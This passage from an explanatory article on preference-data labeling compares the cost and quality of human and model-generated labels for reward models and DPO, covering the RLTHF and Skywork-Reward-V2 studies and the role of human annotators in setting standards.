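The assumed price of human data comes from work in which people tried to provoke harmful responses. Banerjee and colleagues tested only prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but published prices vary far more. Ten thousand comparisons would cost $1,700 at the $0.17 per judgment that Bansal and colleagues paid, and human data would then look competitive on helpfulness. The same number would cost $170,000 at the $17 estimated earlier for a carefully checked pair.

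According to the abstract, synthetic data does well on $200 to $400, and human data closes the gap on helpfulness only at budgets "roughly two orders of magnitude larger", or about 100 times. But the $13,000 human budget is only 33 to 65 times larger. Even that ratio may be too high, because the study has no helpfulness results for human budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, and human data may have caught up well before $13,000.

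A more basic problem is that the two kinds of data differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. The human summary comparisons date from 2020 and contain summaries by much older models, while a 2024 model wrote the synthetic responses. Since SFT trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, some of the synthetic data's advantage probably came from better-written responses. Lee and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test of the labels because it applied both kinds to the same pairs.

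The model gpt-oss-20b graded the results. Its instructions for grading summaries list coverage, accuracy and coherence, and are worded much like those for the judge that labeled the synthetic data. This may have slightly favored models trained on synthetic data, though OpenAI's annotators had considered the same three qualities in 2020.

Two of the researchers checked the grader on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and one agreed with the grader 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so the check is weakest on the task where synthetic data had its clearest advantage.

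All the models are also small. A stronger generator or judge might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, but the study spent no more than $1,000 on synthetic data and did not test this. Its results are good evidence that a team with a few hundred dollars and a small model should start with synthetic data, but much weaker evidence about what a company should do with $500,000.

### Sending the hardest pairs to people

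A team can also have a model label everything and pay people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. To find those labels, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, have GPT-4o label every pair and train a reward model on its labels. They then calculate how much higher the reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one.

Suppose the gap is 3.0 for one pair, −1.0 for a second and −3.2 for a third. The first label is probably right, because a large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the other pairs. A person labels the second pair. The third label conflicts with the pattern so strongly that the method reverses it. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and the AI labels that looked most reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the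 whole dataset.

People labeled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% of those in the Reddit summary data. Agreement with human labels on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. But without any human labels, five rounds of retraining raised agreement on HH-RLHF by less than one percentage point.

The researchers then trained models with DPO on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their responses with the SFT model's:

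| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labeled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with the hardest pairs labeled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs carefully mattered more than simply adding human labels. Xu and colleagues think their method beat fully human labeling because it filtered out noisy labels, but a lead of about two points, with a model as judge, is not strong evidence of that.

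The accuracy figures are surprisingly high, given that Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained entirely on human labels, reached only 72–76% on HH-RLHF and 79% on summaries. The gap may mean that the test pairs in the two studies differ in difficulty, so a team can't count on 90% agreement on ordinary data.

The savings could still be large. For 100,000 pairs at $4 a label, having people label 6% would cost $24,000, plus perhaps $1,000 for the judge, instead of $400,000. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the human labels in the experiment came from the existing datasets, and annotators who see only the hardest pairs would probably take longer on each one and disagree more often.

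### Guiding judges with verified labels

Liu and colleagues used human labels to both teach and correct model judges when they built Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them written and labeled by models. Annotators checked a small part of this data under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and ask language models for help, but they had to make the final judgment themselves.

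The researchers trained a reward model and tested it against the verified labels. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, such as four at a confidence of 0.6 and one at 0.9. A group of language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

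The second stage needed no annotators. The researchers trained another reward model only on human-verified labels and used it to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One rule kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. In total, the filtering kept 26 million pairs.

People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or less than 2% of the final data. At the weekly pace given earlier, annotators would have produced only about 80,000 to 120,000 labels in all, so the true share may be under 0.5%.

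The 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. A Llama policy trained against the new reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained against the best of the team's older reward models.

The human labels seem to account for much of this. In an experiment with an early version of the data, the reward model reached 83 after eight rounds with human guidance but only 74–75 when language models did all the labeling. In a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people added 2.3.

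But most of the gain from human labels depended on giving annotators good tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points. Giving them a language model's description of what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search and model assistance, raised it to 3.2.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often different ways of labeling matched the verified labels:

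| | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by people, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

The combined method has an advantage in this test because people with model assistance also produced the verified labels. The gap between people alone and models alone is more informative, and it is about twice as wide on subjective pairs.

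Stronger judges may narrow that gap. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the best reasoning models on millions of pairs. A judge that combined all the language models from the project averaged 86.0 on the seven tests, close to the scores of their own reward models. It beat their best reward model on the two tests of correctness but did worse on a test of real users' preferences, scoring 75.7 to the reward model's 79.8. A team with limited money for annotators should therefore spend it first on matters of taste, and leave facts and code to models that can search and run programs.

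### What people still supply

People have to decide what counts as better before a model can apply the standard. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* shows the importance of this step in a simpler task, labeling comments about immigrants. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. But they did so only when GPT-5.2's prompt split the task into two questions, one about the comment's subject and one about its hostility. The researchers had written those questions for their human annotators after a pilot with a single question produced very low agreement.

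They also needed human labels to discover which model to trust. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged and wrongly cleared comments, as measured against people's judgments, in about the same proportions as classifiers trained on human labels. Other versions of the model labels flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. An overall agreement rate could hide this pattern, so a check should cover each kind of request separately.

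Checking a judge's agreement with people takes more than 50 comparisons. If the judge agrees with people on 76% of 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points. With 400 pairs it falls to about 4 points, and having one general annotator label each pair costs around $1,600. That is modest for a team about to train on 100,000 of the judge's labels, and the team can use the same sample to test for length bias and decide how many votes are worth buying.

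The hardest judgments to hand over to a model are those on which people reasonably disagree. In their grading prompt for helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues request the ranking "that the majority of humans would give", so a response that a large minority would prefer ranks lower. Human labels can hide disagreement too. Liu and colleagues had annotators follow written guidelines instead of their own tastes, prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any pair an annotator could not decide. They acknowledge that this may not fully capture minority preferences.

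A team that wants to serve people with different values has to ask those people for their judgments and keep the answers separate instead of averaging them. Lee and colleagues similarly say that in medicine, law and employment, where a model judge's biases could do serious harm, the standard should be the judgment of human experts trained to apply strict policies.
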